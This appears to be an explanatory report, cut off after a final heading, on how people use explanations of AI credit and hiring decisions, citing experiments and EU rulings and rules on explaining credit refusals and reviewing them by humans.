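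The plan that Chan registered beforehand, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants, half on each of two pay schemes. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, one half received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and the other half received $1 only if the loan was repaid. The plan also varied several other things:

- Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose.
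- Some of those who could choose first read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some read a hint that it might use demographic ones, and some read no hint.
- For some participants, an odd or even phone number replaced the borrowers' race and gender.
- The explanation was a vague description of the AI, the same description with a SHAP analysis of the financial factors, or a version whose SHAP analysis also covered race and gender.

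These variations separate two motives. A bonus that depends on repayment should make people keener to open an explanation if they want to predict better. It should make them less keen if they would rather not learn that a profitable decision is discriminatory, but only when the explanation might mention race or gender. The phone numbers provide a check, since few people would mind learning that an AI penalises odd numbers.

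### Pay and the wish not to know

The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% opened an explanation when they could. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the scores but less likely to open the explanation. Altiorem reports that the bonus increased the share of people who skipped the explanation by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. Those two figures imply that about 55% of people on fixed pay opened it, compared with about 46% of people on the bonus. The Institute's overall figure is lower than both, probably because it covers a different set of treatments.

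The bonus raised avoidance by about 10 points when a hint drew attention to fairness. The effect nearly vanished when the explanation was presented as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. It "disappeared" according to the 2025 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), but "faded" according to the 2026 abstract, so a small effect may remain. This pattern is good evidence for the second motive, because people who were merely in a hurry, or who thought the score told them enough, would have skipped the financial explanations too.

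However, the bonus accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. On these figures, if a lender stopped rewarding its staff for repayment, they would open about nine more explanations per 100 decisions and still leave 45 closed. Some people on fixed pay may also have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable fact, but others probably just wanted to finish the survey.

When explanations showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the borrowers equally. This implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters still followed the AI. The result held when Chan controlled for how well participants expected the loans to perform, which suggests that they overrode the AI because it seemed unfair rather than inaccurate.

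Whether such an override is productive depends on what counts as a wrong recommendation. If the low-risk borrower really was more likely to repay, the AI's prediction was right and the override costs the lender money. But an accurate prediction can still rest on grounds that a lender should not use. A firm that judges overrides only by repayment would record overriding such a prediction as a mistake.

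Other participants could pay a cent to take a dollar from someone else's bonus. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. A founder who chooses not to see an explanation may therefore look worse to customers than one who never had the option.

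It is hard to tell how strong the effect would be in a young lending firm. Participants had a dollar at stake and would never meet the borrowers. A founder risks their own money on every loan, which could make avoiding the explanation more tempting, but they also have to deal with any discrimination complaints, which is a reason to look at it.

### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. Chan planned to recruit 1,000 to 1,600 participants, who guessed whether a past borrower had repaid and could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. Chan used a standard method to measure how much they valued the explanation. Participants state the highest price they would pay, a computer draws a price at random, and they buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than the one they stated. They have no reason to understate their answer, because it affects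 only whether they buy and not what they pay.

In the Institute's example, the AI rates a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. The explanation reveals whether the gap was the reason. Participants name a price for the explanation, and then learn for free that the borrower spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This private information should make the explanation more valuable, because the AI has probably misjudged the borrower if the gap caused the rating, but may well be correct if something else did.

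Suppose a correct guess earns $1 and borrowers with a high-risk rating repay 30% of the time, whatever the reason for the rating. Without the private information, the best guess is always "default", so the explanation is worth nothing. Now suppose the participant knows about the certificate, and that such a borrower repays 80% of the time if the gap caused the rating and 30% if it didn't. If the two cases are equally likely, the best guess without the explanation is "repay", which is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the participant can guess "repay" in the first case and "default" in the second and be right 75% of the time, so the explanation is worth 20 cents.

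After participants received the private information, the price they would pay for an explanation fell by 25.6%, when it should have risen. They may have felt that they no longer needed an explanation of the gap once they knew about it. Chan attributes the fall to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not think through what they would do after each possible answer. The price rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial took them through this reasoning. Part of that rise could be because participants could also infer the expected response from a tutorial about why explanations are useful.

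This matters for small-business lending. *The Value of Man in AI Man* (2026) notes that many lenders keep loan officers mainly for borrowers about whom soft information, such as the reason for a gap in employment, is important. Officers most need to know what the AI's score already reflects in these cases.

People do like detailed explanations when they are shown them. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants compared two explanations for each of 32 loan decisions, one of which mentioned an additional factor behind the outcome. They judged the fuller explanation more useful in 69% of approvals and 80% of refusals. A lender that ran this kind of test might conclude that its staff wanted more explanation, but half of them might still never open it if it were optional.

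### A model of limited attention

Reading an explanation also takes effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), work out mathematically how explanations affect a person with limited attention. Their model has four parts:

- The person faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will repay, and gains 1 for a right answer.
- A machine predicts the answer. With probability *θ* it is a high-quality machine, which is always right. Otherwise it is right half the time, like a coin toss. The person doesn't know which kind it is.
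- An explanation looks either good or poor, and indicates the machine's quality correctly with probability *ξ*. It is worthless at *ξ* = 0.5 and reveals the quality for certain at *ξ* = 1.
- The person can also investigate the case, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty this removes.

The cost of investigating is

$$C = \lambda\,\bigl(H(p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p')]\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

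where *p* is the person's belief that the borrower will repay before investigating, *p′* is the belief afterwards, and *H* measures uncertainty, which is highest at 50%. The cost of attention, *λ*, is higher when the task is hard or the person is busy. It pays to investigate only up to a confidence of $e^{1/\lambda}/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$, which is 90% when *λ* is about 0.46 and 80% when it is about 0.72. Someone who is already surer than that after seeing the machine's output doesn't investigate at all. The main analysis assumes that a prediction without an explanation never makes the person this sure.

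Suppose half of a lender's applicants would repay and the machine is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Its predictions are then right 75% of the time. When *ξ* = 0.7, an explanation that looks good raises the officer's confidence in a prediction from 75% to 85%, and one that looks poor lowers it to 65%. With *ξ* = 0.9, the figures are 95% and 55%. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 loans. The machine is wrong on 250 of them. The first officer has time to reach 90% confidence, and the second stops at 80%.

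| Officer | Explanation | Right decisions | Wrong predictions followed | Right predictions overridden | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has time | None | 900 | 81 | 19 | – |
| Has time | *ξ* = 0.7 | 900 | 81 | 19 | −11% |
| Has time | *ξ* = 0.9 | 925 | 53 | 22 | −23% |
| Hurried | None | 800 | 183 | 17 | – |
| Hurried | *ξ* = 0.7 | 825 | 150 | 25 | +19% |
| Hurried | *ξ* = 0.9 | 875 | 83 | 42 | +52% |

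The weaker explanation does not change accuracy for the officer with time. At 85% or 65% confidence, she still investigates until she reaches 90%, but on average she has less to find out. The stronger explanation often lets her accept a prediction without investigating, and she is then right 95% of the time. Boyacı and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Below a certain value of *ξ*, explanations save effort without affecting accuracy or reliance. Above it, they reduce overreliance and raise accuracy but increase underreliance, because a poor explanation leads people to override some correct predictions.

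The hurried officer gains more accuracy but works harder. Without an explanation she is 75% sure and wants to reach only 80%, so she investigates very little. A good explanation saves her that small effort, but a poor one with *ξ* = 0.9 lowers her certainty to 55% and leaves her much more to do. Boyacı and colleagues show that when attention takes enough effort, explanations always increase the workload over some range of *ξ*. According to the paper's abstract, this happens when a person has little time for a complex task and doubts the machine. Using an earlier model, described by ESMT Berlin (2023), the same researchers found that even predictions without explanations can add to the workload of people under time pressure.

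One extension of the model accounts for the effort of understanding the explanation. Boyacı and colleagues illustrate it with a maze, adapted from experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in which the machine suggests an exit. An explanation that highlights the path on the maze is easy to follow, but a long list of directions ("down, left, down, left, up") is hard. If understanding the explanation takes too much effort, the person skips it and decides as they would without one.

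More revealing explanations also have to be easier to understand to be worth reading. By the paper's formula, the hurried officer should read the explanation with *ξ* = 0.7 only if removing a given amount of uncertainty this way takes less than about 85% of the effort it would take by investigating the loan. For *ξ* = 0.9 the limit is about 61%, because much of the extra certainty is more than she would have worked to get.

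Boyacı and colleagues show that explanations can still raise effort when one kind of mistake costs more than the other, as when a lender loses more on a default than on a missed customer. They also find that if machines are less accurate when they are easier to explain, the gain in accuracy shrinks as this trade-off worsens and can disappear.

A more doubtful assumption is that people know how reliable the explanations are and adjust their beliefs correctly. In the model, a worthless explanation does no harm because the person ignores it. But screeners at MIT Solve followed fluent narratives without clearly making better decisions, and participants in Chan's second experiment misjudged what an explanation was worth.

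### Optional, automatic or required

An optional explanation is the least burdensome option, and it is reasonable where staff have no motive to avoid it. In lending, Chan's results suggest that staff will leave it unread most often where it could reveal discrimination. People may also ask for reasons only when an output surprises them. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* reports an experiment with a fictitious dating site in which users' wish for an explanation depended on whether the system met their expectations. If the same is true of lending, an officer who expects an applicant to be a bad risk may not ask why the AI agrees.

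When the explanation is displayed automatically, users can't choose whether to see it, but they can still ignore it. Automatic display also has a drawback when there is no bias to find. At the European employment service, automatic explanations did not improve counsellors' assessments and sometimes made them worse.

A lender worried about unfair refusals should require officers to read the explanation before accepting a high-risk rating. If an officer handles ten applications a day, four of them rated high risk, and each explanation takes two minutes to read, this would take eight minutes a day. Some firms might instead require officers to read the explanation before an override, but this would do little about discrimination, because an officer who accepts a biased rating would never have to open it. It would also make agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing. Chan did not test either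 requirement, and a hurried officer may click through an explanation that is hard to understand.

Paying staff for accurate decisions is not a reliable solution either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants sorted genuine reviews from spam under financial incentives and time limits. Their use of the AI's advice got better or worse depending on the combination of pressure and explanation. A cheaper step would be to put a question beside the button, such as "Do you know something about this applicant that the AI may have misread?" This prompts the reasoning that Chan's tutorial taught, though nobody has tested whether one question is enough.

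A lender can also assign bias checks to someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, show in theory that audits of complex models can improve outcomes. They also find that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient when the best model is complex and the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's. The auditor needs an explanation that covers race and gender, because a chart of financial factors alone can make a biased AI look harmless. A model that isn't given an applicant's race may still use a proxy for it, such as a postcode.

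In a two-person lending firm, both founders profit from repayment, so neither is a neutral auditor. They also handle too few applications to detect bias from outcomes. If they refuse 12 of 30 women and 8 of 30 men in a quarter, the refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but a difference that large would often arise by chance. A vendor that serves hundreds of lenders can run the same comparison on thousands of applications, so the founders should ask for its results before they buy.

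## Explaining a refusal of credit under European law

A lender can choose how much of an AI's reasoning its own staff see, but EU law gives it less choice about what to tell the people it refuses. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explains what that phrase covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet is a large credit agency, but the same right applies when a start-up uses an algorithm to refuse customers.

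### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the case as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

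In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing more. CK challenged that decision before a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

The Vienna court had also noticed that the information CK received suggested her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. Even a clear explanation can describe a different calculation from the one that decided the case. The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that the company would have to account for any difference between the two results.

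An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a long list of disclosures, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave each factor, and a year of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used and why it reached its result, so that they can give their view and contest the decision. A firm cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

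The Court added that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It did not say that such a statement would always be enough.

A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Most small firms will probably never need this procedure, since one or two counterfactuals reveal little about a formula.

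### When a bought-in score is the decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those based "solely" on automated processing. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, mostly prevents agencies from avoiding these rules by arguing that they only calculate scores and leave the decision to the lender. The ruling, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, treats a score as an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, keeping or ending a contract. National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023) explains that it is enough for the score to make the person ineligible in practice, so it need not trigger the refusal automatically.

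Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how its buyers use it, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* also argues. Suppose two small lenders buy the same score. One refuses everybody below 50. The other reads each low scorer's bank statements and accepts a third of these applicants. The score is probably the decision at the first lender, but may not be at the second. The ruling sets no percentage for how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. A lender may nearly always agree with the score because it is accurate, but if the lender has never overridden one, it will struggle to show that its staff make the decisions.

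A small firm would be taking a risk if it left explanations to the agency that supplies its credit scores, even though CK's dispute was with the agency and not with the mobile operator. The firm chose the cut-off, and if its own software turns a low score into a refusal, the firm is making an automated decision too. Angry customers also contact the firm first. Before it buys a score, the firm should get the agency to agree in writing to supply the data behind any refusal and at least one counterfactual, quickly enough for the firm to meet the GDPR's usual one-month deadline for answering requests.

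### What counts as human review

The GDPR permits a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The regulation doesn't specify what the human who intervenes has to do.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is more specific in its 2023 guidance on AI and data protection, under which reviewers must play an active part, have the authority and competence to overrule the system, and consider all the input data as well as other relevant factors. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made "meaningful human involvement" the legal test of whether a decision is solely automated. Neither binds a lender in Vienna, but both are useful guides to what a sceptical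 judge might ask.

The EU's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on that output, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

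In practice, a reviewer needs three things:

- authority to change the result, without first persuading whoever set the cut-off;
- access to the inputs, including the applicant's own account, and not just to the score;
- enough time to consider them.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for reviewing a refusal, but some arrangements are plainly inadequate. An employee who confirms 60 refusals in an hour has a minute for each, which is hardly enough to read an application. Reviewing only the refusals that people contest is more manageable. If a firm refuses 50 applicants a month and ten of them object, spending 20 minutes on each objection takes a little over three hours a month.

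A reviewer's authority to override a credit score can also be purely formal. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an author's summary of a study of risk scores in American courts, describes how judges who follow a high score can point to science if things go wrong, while those who depart from it take the blame alone. Explanations made this worse by giving judges a convenient reason to agree with the score. A loan officer is in much the same position if their boss investigates every default that follows an overridden refusal but never asks about good customers who were turned away. Some reviewers also avoid explanations that might reveal discrimination, so a firm can't assume that they have read the explanations on screen.

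In a two-person firm, the reviewer may be the founder who chose the cut-off. The GDPR doesn't forbid this, but the founder should look for facts the score leaves out, not just confirm that it is below 50.

### Which rules apply now

The AI Act's rules were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

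| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR: explanation and human review of automated decisions | Already in force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8): explanation and human review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output, which the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover. The 2026 amendments did not change the date Article 86 takes effect. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027.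 Until then, a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk.

The gap may last longer for older software. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that buys an unchanged 2026 scoring tool in 2029 might therefore be exempt from both Article 86 and the oversight duties, though not from the GDPR.

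Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive provides that right for consumer loans. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, the directive lets borrowers ask for an explanation, a human review and a chance to give their view whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. But the directive protects only consumers. If a loan officer sees a self-employed baker's credit score and refuses her a loan for a new oven, she may fall outside both the directive and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so Article 86 could still matter to her.

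The AI Act eases some requirements for small firms, but not the duty to explain decisions. Amendments to the Act let all small and medium-sized suppliers of high-risk systems use a simpler form of quality management, but this doesn't help a lender that only buys such a system. Firms must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Fines are also lower for small firms. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, a small firm faces the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, and the amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. For breaches of the oversight duties, the figures are €15 million and 3%, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000, though the GDPR has no equivalent cap.

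### Two refusal notices

These rules translate fairly directly into things an interface must do.

| What the applicant needs to do | What the interface needs |
|---|---|
| See which data the system used | A plain list of the facts on file, with a way to report errors |
| Understand the result | The main reasons, and changes that would have altered the result, calculated with the model that made the decision |
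| Give their own view | A box for comments and documents, which the reviewer sees beside the score |
| Contest the decision | A reviewer who can correct the data, rerun the score and reverse the refusal as easily as confirm it |

A notice like this one should meet the judgment, provided that the list of facts is complete and the figures come from the real model:

> We have refused your application for a phone contract at €10 a month. We normally refuse applicants with a credit score below 50 out of 100, and yours is 41. A credit agency, Example Scores, calculated it automatically from your two late payments in the past year, your four months at your current address and your three open credit agreements. The late payments lowered your score most. Without them it would have been 56, and we would have accepted you. With two years at your address and no other change, it would have been 51, which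 is also enough. If any of this is wrong, or there is something we should know, you can reply to this message. Maria Novak will then look at your application again and answer within five working days. She can accept it even if your score stays the same.

This one does not:

> Your application was unsuccessful. Our partner's model calculates default risk as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum of 400 decision trees. Your main feature attributions were PAY_12M (+0.61), ADDR_TEN (+0.34) and OPEN_CR (+0.12). The model weights all data equally. Further details are a trade secret. This decision is final.

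The formula may be accurate, but hardly any customer could use it. The attributions are a little more useful, since a determined reader might guess that PAY_12M relates to payments. But she can't tell whether the agency has recorded two late payments or ten, so she can't spot a mistake. The claim about equal weighting seems to contradict the attributions beside it, and CK faced much the same problem. The firm also has no right to settle the trade-secret question by itself, or to call the decision final when the customer is entitled to contest it.

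A good refusal notice takes more work because someone has to rerun the score with each fact changed, using the version of the model that produced the refusal. If the vendor updates its model every month and keeps no old versions, the resulting counterfactuals may describe a different model from the one used to score the customer.

### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Suppose every figure in the good notice is accurate. The customer now knows why her score was low, but not whether she would have paid her bills. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods cannot settle this. They compare the decision a lender should make by its own standards, *d*, with the one it actually makes, *d̂*:

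$$d = \text{accept if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \hat d = \text{accept if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$$

*x* stands for the applicant's true details and *x̃* for the details on file. The real chance that someone with given details repays is *p*, the model's estimate of it is *p̂*, and the lender's cut-off is *τ*. The applicant has good grounds to overturn a refusal if comparing *p(x)* with *τ* leads to a different decision from comparing *p̂(x̃)* with *τ*.

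A counterfactual explanation might reveal that the model refuses her at an income of €2,000 a month but would accept her at €2,010. Applicants this similar should surely get the same answer, so one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the acceptance at €2,010 rather than her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, even if common sense is correct. The same is true of explanations from Anchors, a method that finds which of an applicant's details are enough to fix the result.

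LIME, which estimates each input's local influence, provides even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a bigger loan raises the chance of approval, which looks absurd. But if the cut-off is 60% and the model gives the applicant 40% when the correct figure is 45%, she would still be refused after the error was corrected.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a refusal. The simplest is evidence that the data are wrong. If the file lists two late payments but the applicant always paid on time, the lender can correct it and rerun the model. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as the professional certificate in Chan's loan experiment that explained a gap in employment.

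The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and other choices might have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but treats this applicant differently. Suppose a vendor trains 20 such models, of which 13 refuse her and 7 accept her. Whichever decision she deserves, at least 7 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. This is a good reason to review the decision, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong, because the refusal was correct if the 13 models are right. A small lender would also need its vendor to make this comparison.

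Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to such evidence, and that firms that supply only standard explanations have not done enough. The CJEU did not go that far. It treated the explanation as a way for people to exercise their other rights, and said a counterfactual might be sufficient. The two positions are compatible if a good counterfactual satisfies the duty to explain but the firm still has a separate duty to hear a challenge properly.

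Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They ask only whether an explanation gives a person enough information to trigger a review, not whether it gives them enough to win. By this standard, a counterfactual can be valuable. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she were a man has a strong case for a review, however likely she is to repay.

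Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of any refusal, and a firm can choose a harmless one about income. An applicant might also be refused only for a combination of characteristics, so that changing her race or her sex alone would make no difference. Five such characteristics give 31 combinations to check. Counterfactuals are also a roundabout way to find a clerical error. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but one about her savings would not. Showing her the file would be quicker, and the GDPR already entitles her to see her data.

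Their remedy is to let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows which ones to ask. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. A start-up can't afford a case worker, but it could allow five questions per refusal and ask a local debt-advice charity to help applicants choose them.

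Górski objects to technical explanations on different grounds. He calls them a "regulatory fiction" when firms comply on paper without helping customers understand the decision, and he wants lenders to justify a refusal as well as explain it. "Your age contributed 40% to the refusal" describes a calculation but doesn't explain why a lender may count age against someone. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's finances, so a lender that relied on socio-demographic data like CK's might struggle to justify a refusal. If so, it should stop using the data, because a better notice would not solve the problem.

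A more optimistic paper, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), ranks explanation methods by how well their properties meet the AI Act's requirements. It notes that the law does not always require explanations tailored to each person and may accept ones written for an average customer, which would make compliance cheaper. But an applicant whose file contains a clerical error needs to see her own data, which an explanation written for an average customer would not include.

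## Choosing job candidates

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so an employer needs staff who understand its output well enough to overrule it. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) tested whether explanations give HR managers that understanding.

The researchers rebuilt a screen from a software vendor's advertising. It ranked job applicants and gave each a letter grade and a skill match. In the original, the top applicant had an A despite matching fewer of the required skills than applicants ranked lower, and nothing on the screen explained why. Most of the commercial screens the researchers looked at did not mention that the results came from AI. A small firm that buys ready-made recruitment software may well get a screen like this.

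All 410 managers, who worked in Germany, first judged the plain screen. Each then saw one of three versions with an added explanation:

- "Important features" named the factors behind the result, but not how much each one counted.
- "What if?" gave counterfactuals.
- "Ranking criteria" described in general terms what the model looks for.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each screen was, and how well they could act on it. All three explanations raised these ratings, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The managers also judged five factual statements about each screen, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Someone guessing at random would get 1.67 right. The table shows the average number of right answers before and after the explanation appeared. An asterisk marks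 a statistically significant change.

| Added explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria made managers feel better informed, but the managers answered about half a question fewer correctly. This may be because "you can't tell" was sometimes the right answer, and people who see a list of criteria may think they can tell. Tiredness may also have played a part, because everyone saw the plain screen first and nobody saw it again. But tiredness should have lowered scores for the important features too.

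The one large gain, among high-literacy managers who saw the important features, is probably smaller than it looks. This group started unusually low, at 1.98, while the other two high-literacy groups started at about 2.4 on average. If it had also started at 2.4, its gain would have been about 1.0 instead of 1.4.

"AI literacy" here is the managers' rating of their own knowledge on 15 statements, such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level". On the plain screen, those who rated themselves highest understood the least. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence, which would be a problem for a start-up that chooses who uses the recruitment tool based on who claims to be good with AI.

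### Catching bad advice about a CV

The managers did not choose any candidates, so their answers don't show whether explanations improve hiring. Five experiments from 2024, with 1,403 students and HR employees, provide more direct evidence. Participants screened 16 CVs for the job of head of quality management at a car company, and half of the applicants met the selection criteria. Most participants also received advice, which was right 75% of the time, and a control group received none.

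| Participants | What the researchers varied | Right without advice | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | Advice labelled as human or AI | 68% | Slightly better with the human label, but not after adjusting for participants' background and attitudes |
| 242 HR employees | Advice labelled as human or AI | 68% | None |
| 328 students | Heatmap on the CV, one minute to read it | 71% | None |
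| 143 students | Heatmap on the CV, no time limit | 73% | None |
| 320 students | Bar chart for each criterion | 72% | None |

"None" means no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of advice. In the third experiment, students who had advice with a heatmap did better than students who had no advice, but not clearly better than those who had advice without the heatmap.

Explanations did not offset the harm done by wrong advice. In all five experiments, people who received wrong advice about a CV did worse on it than people who received no advice. About a tenth of all decisions followed wrong advice, and a quarter of the advice was wrong, so people followed roughly 40% of the wrong advice. The HR employees, who had about three years' experience on average, followed wrong advice about as often as the students did.

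The heatmaps coloured the words on the CV that had supposedly most influenced the AI's decision. Some students found them overwhelming, so the researchers tried simpler bars that showed how fully the applicant met each criterion, with green for 100% and red for anything less. Accuracy did not improve, even though a row of green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable" should have revealed the mistake.

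The bars did change how confident students felt. Students who received wrong advice without an explanation were less confident than those who had no advice, which is a useful warning sign. Those who saw the bars were more confident than those who had no advice. The researchers suggest that some students had spotted the mistake and felt sure about overriding the advice. But if many had, their accuracy should also have risen.

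Only students saw the explanations, so experienced recruiters might use them better. Kalff and Simbeck's results give little reason to expect it.

### When the explanation reveals bias

Hiring tools have a history of bias, and one hope is that explanations will expose it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this on a task recruiters face when they search for candidates online, working out someone's occupation from a short biography. They showed 600 members of the public 14 biographies, each with an AI's recommendation, and asked whether each biography belonged to a professor or a teacher.

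One group saw the biographies with job-related words highlighted, such as "research" and "students". Another saw gender-related words highlighted, such as "husband" and "wife". A third saw no highlights. The highlights came from two real models, each trained on one of the two vocabularies. The researchers picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so everyone received the same recommendations, of which 8 were right and 6 wrong.

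In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw job-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, but their overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59% without highlights, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

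The set of biographies shows why. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers.

| Biography | AI's answer | Number | AI right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher | 3 | Yes |
| Woman, professor | Teacher | 3 | No |
| Man, professor | Professor | 3 | Yes |
| Man, teacher | Professor | 3 | No |
| Woman, professor | Professor | 1 | Yes |
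| Man, teacher | Teacher | 1 | Yes |

Someone who accepted all 14 recommendations would get 8 right. Someone who reversed the 12 stereotyped ones would also get 8 right, because they would correct 6 mistakes and spoil 6 right answers. The word "she" shows that the model uses gender, but it appears in the biographies of both female schoolteachers and female professors. A warning sign helps people find errors only if it appears more often beside wrong outputs than beside right ones.

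Real tools are usually right more often than this one. If a model relies on gendered words to assess 100 applicants and makes the right recommendation for 80 of them, reversing every recommendation would produce 80 mistakes. A disputed factor can also distract from better evidence, as college education seems to have done among the employment counsellors.

The overrides did spread the mistakes more evenly. Without highlights, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19 points to 10, partly by causing more mistakes about men. An employer may value this, since women then miss fewer openings because of a stereotype. But a firm that tracks only this gap could mistakenly believe that its reviewers had learned to spot errors.

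Highlighting job-related words had the opposite effect. It made the AI look fair, and people corrected fewer of its mistakes about male teachers, which widened the gap. Words like "dance" and "engineering" can also be proxies for gender, so a list of reasons that seem job-related doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

A firm that sees gendered words on the screen should complain to the vendor or change the tool, because overriding individual recommendations won't fix the model. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that interfaces should tell people directly how fair the system's results are. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) provides some support for explanations that focus on fairness. In its experiment on parole decisions, such explanations slightly improved decisions but did not significantly reduce people's tendency to go along with the AI.

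### Recruiters who stop looking

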